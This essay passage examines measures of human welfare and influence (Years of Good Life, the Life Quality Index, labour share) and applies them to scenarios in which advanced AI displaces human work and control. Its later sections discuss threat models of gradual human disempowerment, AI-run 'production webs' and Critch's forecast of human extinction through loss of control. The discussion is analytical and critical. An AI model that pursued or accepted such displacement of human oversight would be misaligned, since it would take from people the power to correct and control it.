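In Jones and Klenow's formula, a large enough rise in consumption can make up for any loss of leisure. Lutz and colleagues did not want good conditions in one part of life to cancel out misery in another. They therefore count a year of life as good only if a person meets four minimum standards at once: being out of poverty, thinking clearly enough for everyday purposes, having no serious physical limitations and being reasonably satisfied with life.

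Participants, who were Europeans aged 50 and over, had to be above a poverty line of $5.50 a day, adjusted for local prices. They also had to answer at least two of five arithmetic questions correctly, get up from a chair without using their arms, and rate their satisfaction above 4 out of 10. About 86% passed all four tests.

The researchers then multiply the years people can expect to live at each age by the share of people of that age who pass. If a woman of 20 can expect 60 more years and half the women at every later age meet all four standards, she has 30 Years of Good Life. The actual figure for 20-year-old women was 58 out of 64 remaining years in Sweden and 10 out of 51 in Yemen. In India it was 23 for women and 31 for men, although the women could expect to live three years longer. These comparisons use rougher data than the European ones because Lutz and colleagues had to estimate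 physical ability from other surveys.

The minimum standards make the measure easy to understand, but they hide a slow decline. If a whole population's satisfaction fell from 9 to 5, every year would still count as good, but after a further fall from 5 to 4, no year would.

### A measure built for safety spending

Engineers needed to decide when to stop paying for safety. In 1989 Canada's nuclear regulator and several energy producers sponsored a project at the University of Waterloo on managing risks to the public. The researchers could work out what a safety rule cost for each year of life it saved, but had no way to decide how much was too much. Lind and Nathwani (2012) recall in *Origin and Development of the LQI* that in January 1990 their colleague Ernest Siddall remarked that what really matters is how long you live and how much money you have to enjoy it.

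The Life Quality Index turns that remark into a formula:

L = G^q × E

E is life expectancy at birth, G is GDP per head, and q is the weight given to income. For small changes, this becomes

dL/L = q × dG/G + dE/E

where dG/G and dE/E are the proportional changes in income and life expectancy. A safety rule passes if the right-hand side is positive. Suppose q is 0.2 and a new building code would cost 1% of income. The first term is then 0.2 × −1%, or −0.2%, so the code must raise life expectancy by more than 0.2%. With a life expectancy of 80 years, that is about 58 days, or roughly two months. A code that added three months would pass, and one that added one month would fail, because the country would be giving up more than the extra time was worth.

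The value of q depends on w, the share of their time that people spend working. People who work give up part of their lives for income, so w indicates how they value life against income, and q = w/(1 − w). The Waterloo team first estimated that people spend about a seventh of their lives working, which makes q one-sixth. They later used working hours from 11 rich countries to revise q to 0.146.

In 2004 the engineer Ove Ditlevsen got 0.3 by counting only the 16 hours a day that people do not need for sleep and other necessities. Lind and Nathwani reply that all 24 hours should count, because people can choose to sleep a little more or less. They say this lowers Ditlevsen's figure to 0.2. A later derivation, using data from 27 rich countries between 1976 and 2004, also gave 0.2, which is now the standard value. Pandey and Nathwani (2004) conceded that the formula's original derivation needed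 more explanation and justification.

With q at 0.146, a rule costing 1% of income would have to add 43 days of life to pass, while at 0.3 it would have to add 88. Lind and Nathwani argue that such differences rarely matter in practice. They cite an analysis of 26 American safety regulations, whose costs ranged from $100,000 to $132 million for each death prevented. Fourteen of the regulations passed with q at one-sixth, and the same fourteen would pass with any q between about 0.10 and 0.25. That range includes 0.2 but not Ditlevsen's 0.3, so the method's results may still depend on which estimate of q is used.

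A bigger problem is that the index counts GDP regardless of who receives it. People care how income is distributed, which weakens Lind and Nathwani's comparison of a society to a gas that a physicist can describe by its temperature, volume and pressure without following each molecule. If machines raised output tenfold, G^0.2 would rise by 58%. Life expectancy could then fall from 80 years to about 51 before the index fell below its starting point, even if the machines' owners received the whole gain. The index works reasonably well for small safety decisions in a country where most people share in the income, but it would be a poor way to judge the replacement of people by machines.

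### Living well without jobs

Suppose the islanders buy machines that do all the farming, and they share the harvest equally. They spend their days fishing for pleasure, teaching their children and building boats. Nobody has a job, so the island fails completely on job security, which the human-sustaining model of civilisation counts as a human interest.

The island scores well on the other measures. The islanders have the capabilities on both lists, provided they jointly control the machines, and they can report being satisfied. In Jones and Klenow's formula, work only lowers welfare, so on their figures for the United States, welfare would rise by more than a third if everyone stopped working and consumed as much as before.

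Only the Life Quality Index would have a problem if nobody worked, because it uses working time, w, to set the weight on income, q. Both would be zero, so any safety rule that added even a minute of life would pass, however much it cost. The later derivation divides by labour's contribution to output, which would also be zero, so the formula would give no answer. An analyst could keep the old value of 0.2, but people's behaviour would no longer support it.

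It seems wrong to call the islanders' society unhealthy just because they have no jobs. Job security is a proxy for other things, such as a reliable income and a place in society, and a proxy can fail when circumstances change. VanderWeele and colleagues' figures support this. People who were unemployed and looking for work scored 6.51 on flourishing, compared with 7.20 for employees. Retired people scored 7.32, although most of them have no job either. The gap between unemployed people and employees ranged from 1.5 points in the United States to less than 0.1 in Kenya. These comparisons do not show what causes what, since unhappy people may find it harder to get work, and retired people are older and often have pensions. But they are hard to reconcile with the idea that people need a job as such.

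Money alone may not replace a job. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where the only factory had closed. The unemployed had far more free time, yet they borrowed about half as many library books as before, and many men could hardly say how they had spent the day. The villagers were also very poor, so the study cannot separate the effects of idleness from those of poverty. Jahoda later argued that, besides income, a job gives people a timetable, company, status and a shared purpose. A risk manager who dropped job security from her list of indicators would need other measures for these, as well as for income.

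Workers can also refuse to work, which gives them some power over employers and governments. The islanders have lost that power but do not miss it, because they own the machines together.

### Contented people with no say

On a second island, one man owns the machines. He gives everybody the same generous share of the harvest that people receive on the first island, and they live just as long and are just as satisfied. But they cannot vote him out, leave or change how he runs things. Life satisfaction, Years of Good Life, the Life Quality Index and Jones and Klenow's welfare score are the same on both islands. The islands would differ on Nussbaum's list but not on the three basic capabilities.

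Lutz and colleagues hope that answers to the satisfaction question will reflect values such as freedom, trust and equality, since people can consider these when they rate their lives. That works for people who know what they lack and resent it, but it would fail for islanders who had grown up under the owner and expected nothing else, as it may have failed for the widows near Calcutta.

Asking people directly about their influence is better, but they can misjudge how much they have. VanderWeele and colleagues asked whether people felt they had a political voice. India ranked higher on this question than on most others, and Sweden ranked lower, although it is one of the world's most secure democracies. Swedes may expect more from their politicians. A measure of human influence would therefore need evidence of both what people can change and whether they feel heard.

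The difference between the islands affects their likely future, but a survey of welfare today would not show it. Suppose each island scores 100 for welfare now, and each has a 2% chance every year of a bad decision that would halve the score. On the first island, people notice and reverse the decision within a year. On the second, they can't, so the damage is permanent. In the thirtieth year, expected welfare is 99 on the first island and about 77 on the second.

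If influence matters because it helps predict welfare, a welfare score could in principle include that forecast without a separate component for influence. But this would require knowing how reliable the owner and his heirs will be and how many mistakes they will make over thirty years. It is much easier to find out whether the islanders can overrule him. For risk management, this is a good enough reason to record influence separately, like any other sign that a society is in danger while its people are still doing well.

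It is harder to settle whether influence matters for its own sake. Suppose the owner were certain to be kind and competent forever. Some people would see no loss in having no influence, since most of us are happy to have clean water without helping to run a waterworks. But Sen distinguishes a person's well-being from her agency, which is her ability to pursue goals she values, including goals that do nothing for her own comfort. An islander who wanted to protect a colony of seabirds could be well fed and cheerful and still fail because the owner wanted the cliff. Anyone who thinks she has lost something has to count influence as part of a good life, as well as a way to prevent bad decisions.

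Neither argument makes influence more important than everything else. The first island's voters might use their influence to cancel the sea wall, and on a measure that counted only influence, the island would still get the highest score until the storm arrived. Influence therefore has to be a separate component, measured in addition to welfare and survival.

### Fewer people and taller skeletons

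Suppose the original farming islanders have fewer children, and their number falls from 10,000 to 5,000. With twice as much land each, they live a fifth better. Life satisfaction, Years of Good Life, the Life Quality Index and Jones and Klenow's score are all averages, so they can all improve. If the official instead adds up everybody's welfare, the total falls from 10,000 to 6,000. But a total has the opposite fault, because it would rise to 11,000 if the island had 20,000 people living only 55% as well as today.

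If a plague had killed half the islanders, the survivors would also have twice as much land each. Life expectancy would collapse in the year of the plague, but the averages could later be as high as if people had chosen smaller families. If everybody died, the average would be undefined. Anyone who puts an average into the loss formula therefore has to decide separately how to score an empty world and how to count the people who died.

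Something similar may have happened in western Europe. After the western Roman Empire broke up in the fifth century, production and trade shrank so much that the change would count as a disaster by almost any growth-centred measure. The historian Bryan Ward-Perkins describes in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) how good pottery, tiled roofs and small coins became scarce in many places. In Britain, potters stopped using the wheel. Cattle, which had grown larger under Roman rule, became smaller again.

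Human skeletons give a different picture. Adult height depends partly on food and illness in childhood, so researchers use it as a proxy for early health. In a 2005 study of about 9,500 people who lived in Europe over two thousand years, Nikola Koepke and Joerg Baten found that average heights stagnated under the Roman empire and rose in the fifth and sixth centuries, in several regions at once. A 2008 study by Monica Giannecchini and Jacopo Moggi-Cecchi of about a thousand skeletons from central Italy likewise found that people were shorter in the Roman period than in the Iron Age or the Middle Ages.

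Willem Jongman and colleagues, in *Health and Wealth in the Roman Empire* (2019), used bones from about 10,000 people and found that body size fell in the last two centuries BC and began to recover in the second century AD. The recovery began about three hundred years before the western empire ended, so the empire's collapse cannot have started it. Body size tended to be smaller when the population was larger, so epidemics and falling numbers, which left more land and perhaps more meat and milk for each survivor, could explain much of the change.

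The skeletons may also be a biased sample. Romans often cremated their dead in the early empire, which leaves no bones long enough to measure, and the people they buried may not have been typical. Taller migrants from the north could have raised the average without any local family eating better. Archaeologists can date many graves only roughly. Height is also weak evidence of whether people lived in fear of raiders, or of how many died in the wars and epidemics that left the survivors with more land.

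Luke Kemp, a researcher on catastrophic risk at the University of Cambridge, uses the Roman case in a broader argument in *Goliath's Curse* (2025). He calls large, unequal societies "Goliaths", hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control their labour and energy. Such societies grow where rulers can seize stored grain, monopolise weapons and stop people from leaving. In his account, growing inequality then weakens them, as elites fight one another and take more from everybody else. When a Goliath falls, ordinary people may escape taxes, forced labour and conscription, and their health sometimes improves. Kemp thinks these benefits are easy to miss because rulers and their scribes, who had the most to lose, wrote most of the surviving records.

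Kemp makes a good point that monuments, trade and tax revenue show how much a state could collect, and a peasant might reasonably have wanted it to collect less. The height data are consistent with his view, but they cannot show that escape from domination made people taller, because a falling population would have had a similar effect. They are also averages over survivors, so they leave out the people who died, as the island's score did after the plague.

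He expects a collapse today to be far worse for people than earlier ones, because states now have nuclear weapons and most people depend on supplies they cannot produce themselves. A farmer in Roman Gaul could keep growing food after the state stopped collecting taxes, but a modern city whose supply chains failed would soon run out of insulin.

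## When output grows without people

After the western Roman Empire broke up, output fell while the survivors may have become healthier. Advanced AI could cause the opposite, an economy that grows quickly while people lose their incomes or influence. Growth-centred measures would not show the loss. Some human-centred indicators would show it much earlier than others, and a few might never show it.

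### Firms that serve other firms

Risk-First bases its account of AI rivalry partly on an idea it credits to the engineer Eric Drexler, that AI may arrive as many competing agents, rather like corporations without human employees, instead of as one superintelligence. It also draws on the historian Yuval Noah Harari's idea that AI could develop its own goals and even its own culture. If firms run by such systems traded mainly with one another, the human economy might become less important.

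Suppose a mine run by software sells copper to an automated chip factory. The factory sells chips to a data centre, which rents computing power to the mine. Nobody works in this loop or buys anything from it. GDP would exclude the copper because it is not a final good, but would count every new drill, factory and data centre as investment. GDP could therefore grow along with the loop, even though the loop produced nothing for people to consume.

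Risk-First argues that this is already beginning, and gives algorithm-driven hedge funds and technology companies with few staff as examples. These examples are weak because a hedge fund has human investors who can withdraw their money, and most technology companies depend on human customers. Risk-First's comparison with outsourcing is more useful. When a firm moves its call centre abroad, workers at home lose their jobs but the new workers have wages to spend, whereas nobody receives those wages if the firm gives the work to machines.

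*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites earlier descriptions of such an economy. In 2023 the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell called a closed loop of automated companies a "production web". These companies would have no commercial reason to protect people, because they would neither employ people nor sell to them. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined a more extreme case, which he called a "Disneyland with no children", in which a civilisation keeps growing after human consciousness has disappeared from it.

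Bostrom's image is this alarming only if the machines feel nothing. It also describes the end of a process, when no people are left. While people are still alive, AI-run firms might supply them very well, and the mine's copper might go into kettles that people use. To judge whether growth would stop benefiting people, an analyst needs to know why it has usually benefited them so far.

### Why institutions have served people

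Kulveit and colleagues think economies and governments serve people partly because people make them, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, but more because economies and governments depend on people. A woman can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. In the United States, pay has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%.

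Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey him. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for educated workers and motivated soldiers encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights. They contrast this with "rentier states", which get their income from sources such as oil and can give their citizens less attention.

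Dependence does not guarantee good treatment, though. Plantation owners needed the people they enslaved but treated them appallingly, and those people could rarely withhold their labour. Governments also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, but who can withhold their votes. So it is more convincing to claim only that people have power when an institution needs something they can withhold. This still supports the rest of the argument, because people whose work nobody needs lose one of the main things they can withhold.

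The next premise is that AI can fill people's roles more cheaply. Training a lawyer takes years, but a firm that has one capable AI system can run another copy for the price of the computing power. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work, people may have no other work to move to. Employers also pay social security contributions and obey minimum wage laws when they hire people, but face few equivalent costs when they use AI.

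Competition then rewards organisations that replace people with AI. Suppose a retailer has managers check every order, while its rival lets an AI system order stock within seconds. If the rival's prices are lower, the retailer has to copy it or lose customers. Governments face similar pressure in defence. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them will train for it, which leaves employers more dependent on AI. All of this can happen without anyone intending the overall result or any AI system disobeying instructions.

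People could lose influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, raises the possibility that teams of people and AI systems might outcompete people working without AI, even if the teams' work reflected human values less well. For example, a newspaper might keep all its journalists while their AI tools increasingly determined which stories seemed worth writing.

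Kulveit and colleagues conclude from these premises that economic growth could stop serving human interests. They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which people cannot meet their basic needs even though the economy is rich. Relative disempowerment could look attractive because it might bring less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Measures of human welfare might therefore rise along with GDP.

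### The same process on four indicators

The table below applies the argument to an imaginary country. All the numbers are invented except the 60% share for pay in the first row. The government taxes wages at 30% and all other income at 15%. The last column gives the proportion of government revenue that comes from wages, which shows how far the government depends on people's work.

| Step | GDP | Total wages | Labour's share of income | Revenue from wages |
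|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions need people | 100 | 60 | 60% | 75% |
| AI can do some of the work more cheaply | 130 | 72 | 55% | 71% |
| Competition replaces people | 300 | 75 | 25% | 40% |
| Growth no longer depends on people | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 8% |

GDP rises at every step. Wages also rise until the last one, because people are still scarce in the jobs that AI can't yet do. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model with the same pattern, in which pay grows at first and then collapses before automation is complete. A minister who watched wages would see nothing wrong until most of the replacement had happened.

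Labour's share and the revenue from wages both fall from the start, but total revenue rises from 24 to 156. The finance ministry would therefore have no budgetary reason to worry and might even favour faster replacement.

None of the four indicators shows whether people can still remove their government. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and Kulveit and colleagues expect automated weapons and surveillance to weaken this check on rulers. A country could automate its army while most people still had jobs, and its labour share would hardly change.

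The argument also doesn't establish how low an indicator can go before a government stops listening. Kulveit and colleagues list such thresholds as open research questions. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the broader criticism that accounts of gradual disempowerment invoke social institutions without adequately explaining how they work. The table has the same weakness because it doesn't explain why 25% should be safer than 4%.

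### A human economy and a machine economy

Critch gave a darker version of the argument in 2024. He separates a human economy of industries that serve people, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment, from a machine economy that serves machines. In what he calls "industrial dehumanisation", automation spreads until the machine economy can sustain itself. People then die out because of pollution, exhausted resources, armed conflict or some combination.

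Critch thinks making AI obedient would not prevent this, because some people would tell their machines to carry on. He expects between 1 and 10% of humanity to accept the process and to gain power from it until the machines replace them too. He thinks more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are already comfortable with human extinction in the service of other goals. He bases this estimate on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, who are not a random sample even of AI developers.

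Critch estimates a chance of about 35% that humanity loses control of one of the first highly capable AI systems and dies out as a result. He adds 50% for extinction through industrial dehumanisation, making about 85% in total. He expects most of the additional danger to arise between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying by 2050. These are personal judgements, and he presents no model that others could use to derive them. He asks readers to treat the total as a forecast they can help to change.

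A reader objected that loss of control would come first. The reader argued that technology able to run an economy without people within ten years could also kill everyone sooner, deliberately or by accident, so the industrial route would add little to the risk. Critch agreed about the next ten years, but his 50% covers deaths up to 2050, and he had already included any case in which loss of control leads to industrial dehumanisation in the 35%. He showed that the two figures are consistent but gave no reason to believe either.

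To prevent industrial dehumanisation, Critch wants people to coordinate worldwide to protect industries that serve humans. He calls this regulatory capture, a term that normally refers to an industry bending its regulators to its own interests. Humanity would bend regulators in the same way, as a special interest group competing with machines. Among these industries, Critch favours healthcare. He has co-founded a company that uses AI to collect patients' records and research their medical questions, so he also has a commercial interest in the strategy.

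The same reader asked how people could maintain such protection without economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch answered that they couldn't, and that people would have to keep some economic or political power over machines. He thinks they still have some in healthcare, as its final customers. He puts the chance of success at about 15%.

This concedes most of the objection. A hospital company has a reason to keep its patients alive, but only while they or their government can pay. If the machine economy grew a hundredfold and healthcare only doubled, hospitals would have little influence when competing for land or electricity. Protecting an industry also does not protect its workers, since machines could staff the hospitals. Analysts could not use healthcare's share of GDP to measure human influence either, because it rises when people get sicker.

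Another reader was more hopeful because most wealth and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. If the decline took many years, AI tools might help them see it coming and agree on a response. This is a reasonable objection to Critch's 50%, provided people notice the decline while they still have that power.

### Wages after full automation

Many economists would doubt that people become poor once machines can do everything. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, given enough computing power, or "compute", and assumes that compute keeps growing without limit. Some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. Growth can continue without more supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts.

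In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck and all workers have the same skill, output eventually becomes

Y = A × (Q + αH)

Q is the amount of compute and H is the number of workers. Replacing one worker takes α units of compute, and each unit of compute produces A units of output. A worker therefore earns A × α, the value of the compute she saves. Labour's share of income is αH / (Q + αH).

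Suppose the island has 10,000 workers and A and α are both 1. With 10,000 units of compute, output is 20,000 and half of it goes to workers. With 990,000 units, output is 1,000,000 and workers receive 1%. Each worker earns 1 in both cases, so all of the growth goes to the owners of the computers.

Restrepo's rough figures suggest that this could be either close or far away. He cites estimates that a human brain performs at least 10^16 operations a second, and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10^21. Eight billion brains would then perform at least 80,000 times as many operations as the computers. But he also cites an estimate that computing capacity could eventually reach 10^54, which would make human brains a negligible part of the total. Nobody knows whether replacing a worker would take as many operations as her brain performs.

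A common argument that people will still have work relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still employs him, because her time is worth more in court. By the same reasoning, people should keep the jobs in which AI's advantage is smallest.

But the lawyer employs an assistant because she has only so many hours. If she could cheaply create copies of herself, some would do the typing. In Restrepo's model, compute keeps growing while the number of people does not. If only people did some of the bottleneck work, they would limit growth in everything else, so compute moves into their jobs too. People can still work alongside the machines or keep some supplementary jobs, but they can't earn more than it would cost to replace them. Comparative advantage therefore protects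 some paid work without giving workers a share of the growth.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, a representative group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn more than outside it. In competitive markets, employers would have to match those earnings.

Restrepo's argument assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce resources. If workers also needed land, they would have to outbid the machines' owners for it. He accepts that total wages could fall in that case, but says wages and returns to land together would still rise. This would help an islander who owned a field. Her tenant might earn as much grain as before and still lose his home because a data centre's owner could pay more for the site. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same danger, in which people can't afford necessities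 in a wealthy economy.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, doubt that workers are sure to benefit, even leaving land aside. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. Thompson and colleagues also warn that the owners of AI firms could turn their wealth into overwhelming political power, and that workers might then no longer receive the market value of their work.

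They also expect the transition could be slow. Chip performance per dollar grew about 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of visual tasks that computers can already do, such as inspecting goods, which found that employing people would in many cases remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. These findings weaken any forecast with a date, including Critch's, but do not change the final outcome in Restrepo's model.

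Some jobs may never go to machines. People watch athletes partly because the athletes are human, so a faster robot would not be a substitute. But Thompson and colleagues show that growth can continue without limit even if machines do only some kinds of work. Athletes would keep their jobs, though their combined share of income could still shrink towards zero.

The dispute about wages matters a great deal to workers but makes little difference to labour's share. If wages in the last row of the earlier table were 80 instead of 40, people would earn a third more than at the start, but their share would still be only 8%.

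Restrepo's model cannot test the final step of the argument about disempowerment. As Thompson and colleagues point out, he uses a single formula for both how work produces goods and how much consumers value them, so output is by definition something people want. He also lists feeding and sheltering people among the likely bottlenecks. A production web would not need to produce food for people, but the model cannot represent growth that nobody wants.

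### Owning the machines or living on a payment

People could live on profits instead of wages. If each islander owned an equal part of the machines, labour's share of income could fall to 1% while everyone got richer. Kulveit and colleagues accept that owning shares, government payments or a universal basic income might keep people prosperous, but doubt that these would preserve people's influence.

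On ownership, they cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. English landowners were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began, but they lost power to entrepreneurs because most of the new wealth didn't come from land. Suppose a family's wealth grows by 5% a year while total wealth grows by 10%. After 30 years the family is more than four times as rich, but its share of the total has fallen by three-quarters.

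A family that held shares in every company and reinvested all its profits would avoid the landowners' fate. But it would need something else to live on, and many families own no shares. The family's ownership would also depend on courts and police continuing to enforce it.

A government could instead tax AI firms and pay everyone an income. This might prevent poverty, but people would then depend on the state rather than the state on them. They could no longer threaten to withhold their work or taxes, and the government could threaten to cut off their payments. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because an attempt to correct the economy makes people rely more on the state.

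*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a "token tax" on AI, uses oil states to support the same worry. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are better examples of relative disempowerment because their governments have shared much of the oil money with citizens but given them little power to replace their rulers.

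Norway also earns a great deal from oil and is a secure democracy. But it was already a secure democracy before it found the oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay tax, so it does not show what would happen if nearly everyone stopped. Its history does fit the advice in *Position* that governments should pass such a tax before they lose their reasons to look after citizens.

Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing the income from it. This would make a country resemble the island whose people own their machines together. If officials controlled the compute and citizens only received a payment, the country would be closer to the island with a single generous owner, even if incomes were the same.

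### What labour's share shows in 2026

American workers received 53.0% of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This preliminary figure is the lowest since the series began in 1947. It covers about three-quarters of GDP and excludes government and charities, so it is not comparable with the 60% of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues cite.

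The share was 1.6% lower than a year earlier, according to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), a page from a public database of economic statistics. That is a drop of about 0.9 of a percentage point, from roughly 53.9%. At that pace, the share would reach the 25% in the third row of the table in about three decades.

But the share was falling long before today's AI systems existed. It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *a new low for american workers* (2026). Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline to weaker unions and companies moving factories abroad, and more recently to automation and possibly AI. Over the latest year, the share fell about twice as fast as its average pace since 2000, but one year is too short to establish a new trend. The Bureau has also revised its figures since the summer,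 when news reports gave 52.8% or 52.9% for the second quarter.

The Bureau's other figures do not show people losing their place in the economy. Over the year to the third quarter, hours worked rose by 0.2% and hourly pay rose by 1.0% after inflation. Output per hour rose by 2.1%, so pay grew more slowly than productivity. The second row of the table has the same pattern, which weaker unions could also produce without any AI.

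Global figures suggest the same trend. UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024) quotes an economist at the International Labour Organization, who said that labour income had grown by 53% and productivity by 58%. The organisation warned that generative AI could push pay down further.

Labour's share can show a shift of income away from work, but not its cause. It can also miss a shift among workers, because it includes the salaries of executives and AI engineers. If a million clerks lost their jobs and a few thousand engineers earned as much in total as the clerks had, the share would stay the same.

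### Looking for influence directly

Some indicators come closer to measuring what people can control. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. National accounts currently count income from an AI system as a return to capital, as they would for a conveyor belt, so an analyst can't use them to distinguish a company that has bought better tools from one that has handed over its decisions to AI.

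Household consumption as a share of GDP is easier to find. It would fall if AI-run firms invested mainly in one another, as in the loop of the mine, the factory and the data centre. But it can be low for ordinary reasons. In China it is only about two-fifths, largely because household saving and national investment are high. A low level alone would therefore mean little, but a sudden fall would be worth investigating.

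Kulveit and colleagues also suggest counting how many major corporate decisions AI systems mainly make, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. These would be good indicators of AI influence if companies reported them honestly, but it is hard to tell who mainly made a decision. A manager who approves 300 AI recommendations a day has signed every decision but may not have made any of them. An auditor could look at how often managers reject a recommendation, though a low rate might just mean that the advice was good.

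For politics, they propose tracking AI's role in writing and applying laws, and the complexity of those laws as a proxy for whether people can understand them. Tax codes were hard to understand long before AI, so complexity would give many false alarms. For culture, they propose measuring the share of widely consumed material that humans make. That share could fall even if audiences were choosing freely, for instance because they preferred AI-made films.

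It is hard to establish whether audiences would be choosing freely. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can in principle recognise a loss of economic or political power, but that cultural disempowerment is self-concealing, because culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it. If AI systems gradually changed what people found worth protecting, those people might never feel that they had lost anything, and they would tell surveys they were content. But this argument makes contentment compatible with any amount of disempowerment, so no survey could refute it. Comparing heavy AI users with similar people who are not heavy users would at least test it.

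Sienicki and Sienicki score effective human influence on a single scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). They do not claim to be able to measure it, and they note that the score does not show who holds the influence or which decisions people can still contest. A society in which a dozen AI owners decided everything might score well if the analyst asked only whether humans were in charge.

A low score also does not show that the loss is permanent. Suppose two cities let AI systems decide who receives housing support. One has kept its trained staff and paper records, and could take the work back within a month. The other has dismissed everyone who knew how to do it. Both councils can legally switch the system off, and both would get the same score for influence over today's decisions. An inspector could tell them apart by asking each council to run the service without AI for a week.

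## Whose interests and whose values the measure should express

There is little point in testing whether a council could take its decisions back from AI unless somebody ought to be able to. Most people would say that people ought to, because a measure of civilisational health should reflect what people care about. That phrase combines two questions: whose lives count towards the score, and whose judgement decides what makes those lives go well. A baby's life counts, for example, although she has no say in what is good for her. An official who measures the island's health has to decide whether the hens count and whether the islanders should be the ones to decide that.

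### Three definitions of the worst outcome

The choice of whose lives to count makes the most difference when assessing existential catastrophe, the worst risk a register could contain. The philosopher Hilary Greaves compares several definitions of the term in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023).

The narrowest definition is the extinction of the human species. Greaves finds two faults in it. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction is worth planning against. And our descendants slowly evolving into a different species would not in itself be a reason for concern. She therefore changes the definition to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", where "sentient" means able to have experiences that feel good or bad. Under this definition, AI replacing humanity need not be a catastrophe, provided the AI is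 both intelligent and sentient.

Even the improved version misses disasters that people survive. A nuclear war might leave a few survivors who never rebuild, or a dictator with advanced technology might control the whole world forever. Greaves covers these cases by using expected value, the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

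E[V] − E[V with C] > α × (E[V] − E[V with X])

Here X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity, so the difference on the right is what humanity's future is worth on average. The fraction α has to be large. Greaves suggests 90%, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

She prefers that "with C" cover what the event would cause and exclude what it would only reveal. Suppose AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only the dictator's inner circle knows. If the public finds out years later, people lose hope then, but the catastrophe was the takeover.

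Most writers on the subject define existential catastrophe as a loss of potential. Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which might mean the loss of the best future still possible. Greaves tests this reading on a dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling. On this reading, humanity has lost no potential, because the best future is still possible, even though humanity's prospects are terrible. She concludes that "potential" works only as another name for expected value.

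Two cases show how these definitions differ. In one, people die out but leave behind machines whose lives go very well. In the other, people live comfortably for as long as the Earth can support them, but never make another technical advance.

| Definition | People die out, machines flourish | Comfortable, permanent stagnation |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction of the human species | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
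| Premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life from Earth | No catastrophe if the machines are sentient | No catastrophe |
| Loss of most expected value | No catastrophe if the machines' future is worth about as much as ours was | Depends on how good a future people could expect |
| Loss of the best future still possible | No catastrophe if the machines could still reach it | Catastrophe if that future was far better and there is no way out |

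Suppose humanity's future is worth 100 on average, with extinction at zero. A stagnant future worth 8 would be a catastrophe whether α is 50% or 90%, because it loses 92. One worth 30 would be a catastrophe only at 50%, and one worth 60 would not be a catastrophe at either threshold. The people in the stagnant future could be equally happy in all three cases, and the classification would still differ because the analyst had expected different things of the future those people missed.

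### Future people, animals and machines

Greaves uses extinction as her benchmark because she assumes it would be enormously bad, but she acknowledges that this is controversial. The assumption follows naturally from the total view, which holds that the value of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives. Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. The assumption is less clear on these views because people who are never born do not miss anything.

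The case for counting future people is strongest when they will exist whatever we do. If the islanders bury poison that leaks in 200 years, a child who falls ill then suffers as much as one who falls ill today. It is harder to say that the islanders would wrong anyone by having no children. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom *Democratising Risk* cites, thinks extinction is wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because millions of people would never be born.

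But it is difficult to count the sick child while ignoring everyone who might never be born. Even trivial actions can affect which people will exist. If burying the poison changed the islanders' routines enough for different couples to meet, the sick child would not have been born without the burial. The burial then has not made her worse off, yet it still seems wrong.

The case against counting possible people is that there could be so many of them. *Democratising Risk* cites a low estimate of 10^16 future people, even if humanity never leaves the Earth. If a measure counted them all, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth 10 billion lives. An analyst using it would have to prefer that reduction to saving seven billion people from a disaster that the rest of humanity would survive and recover from.

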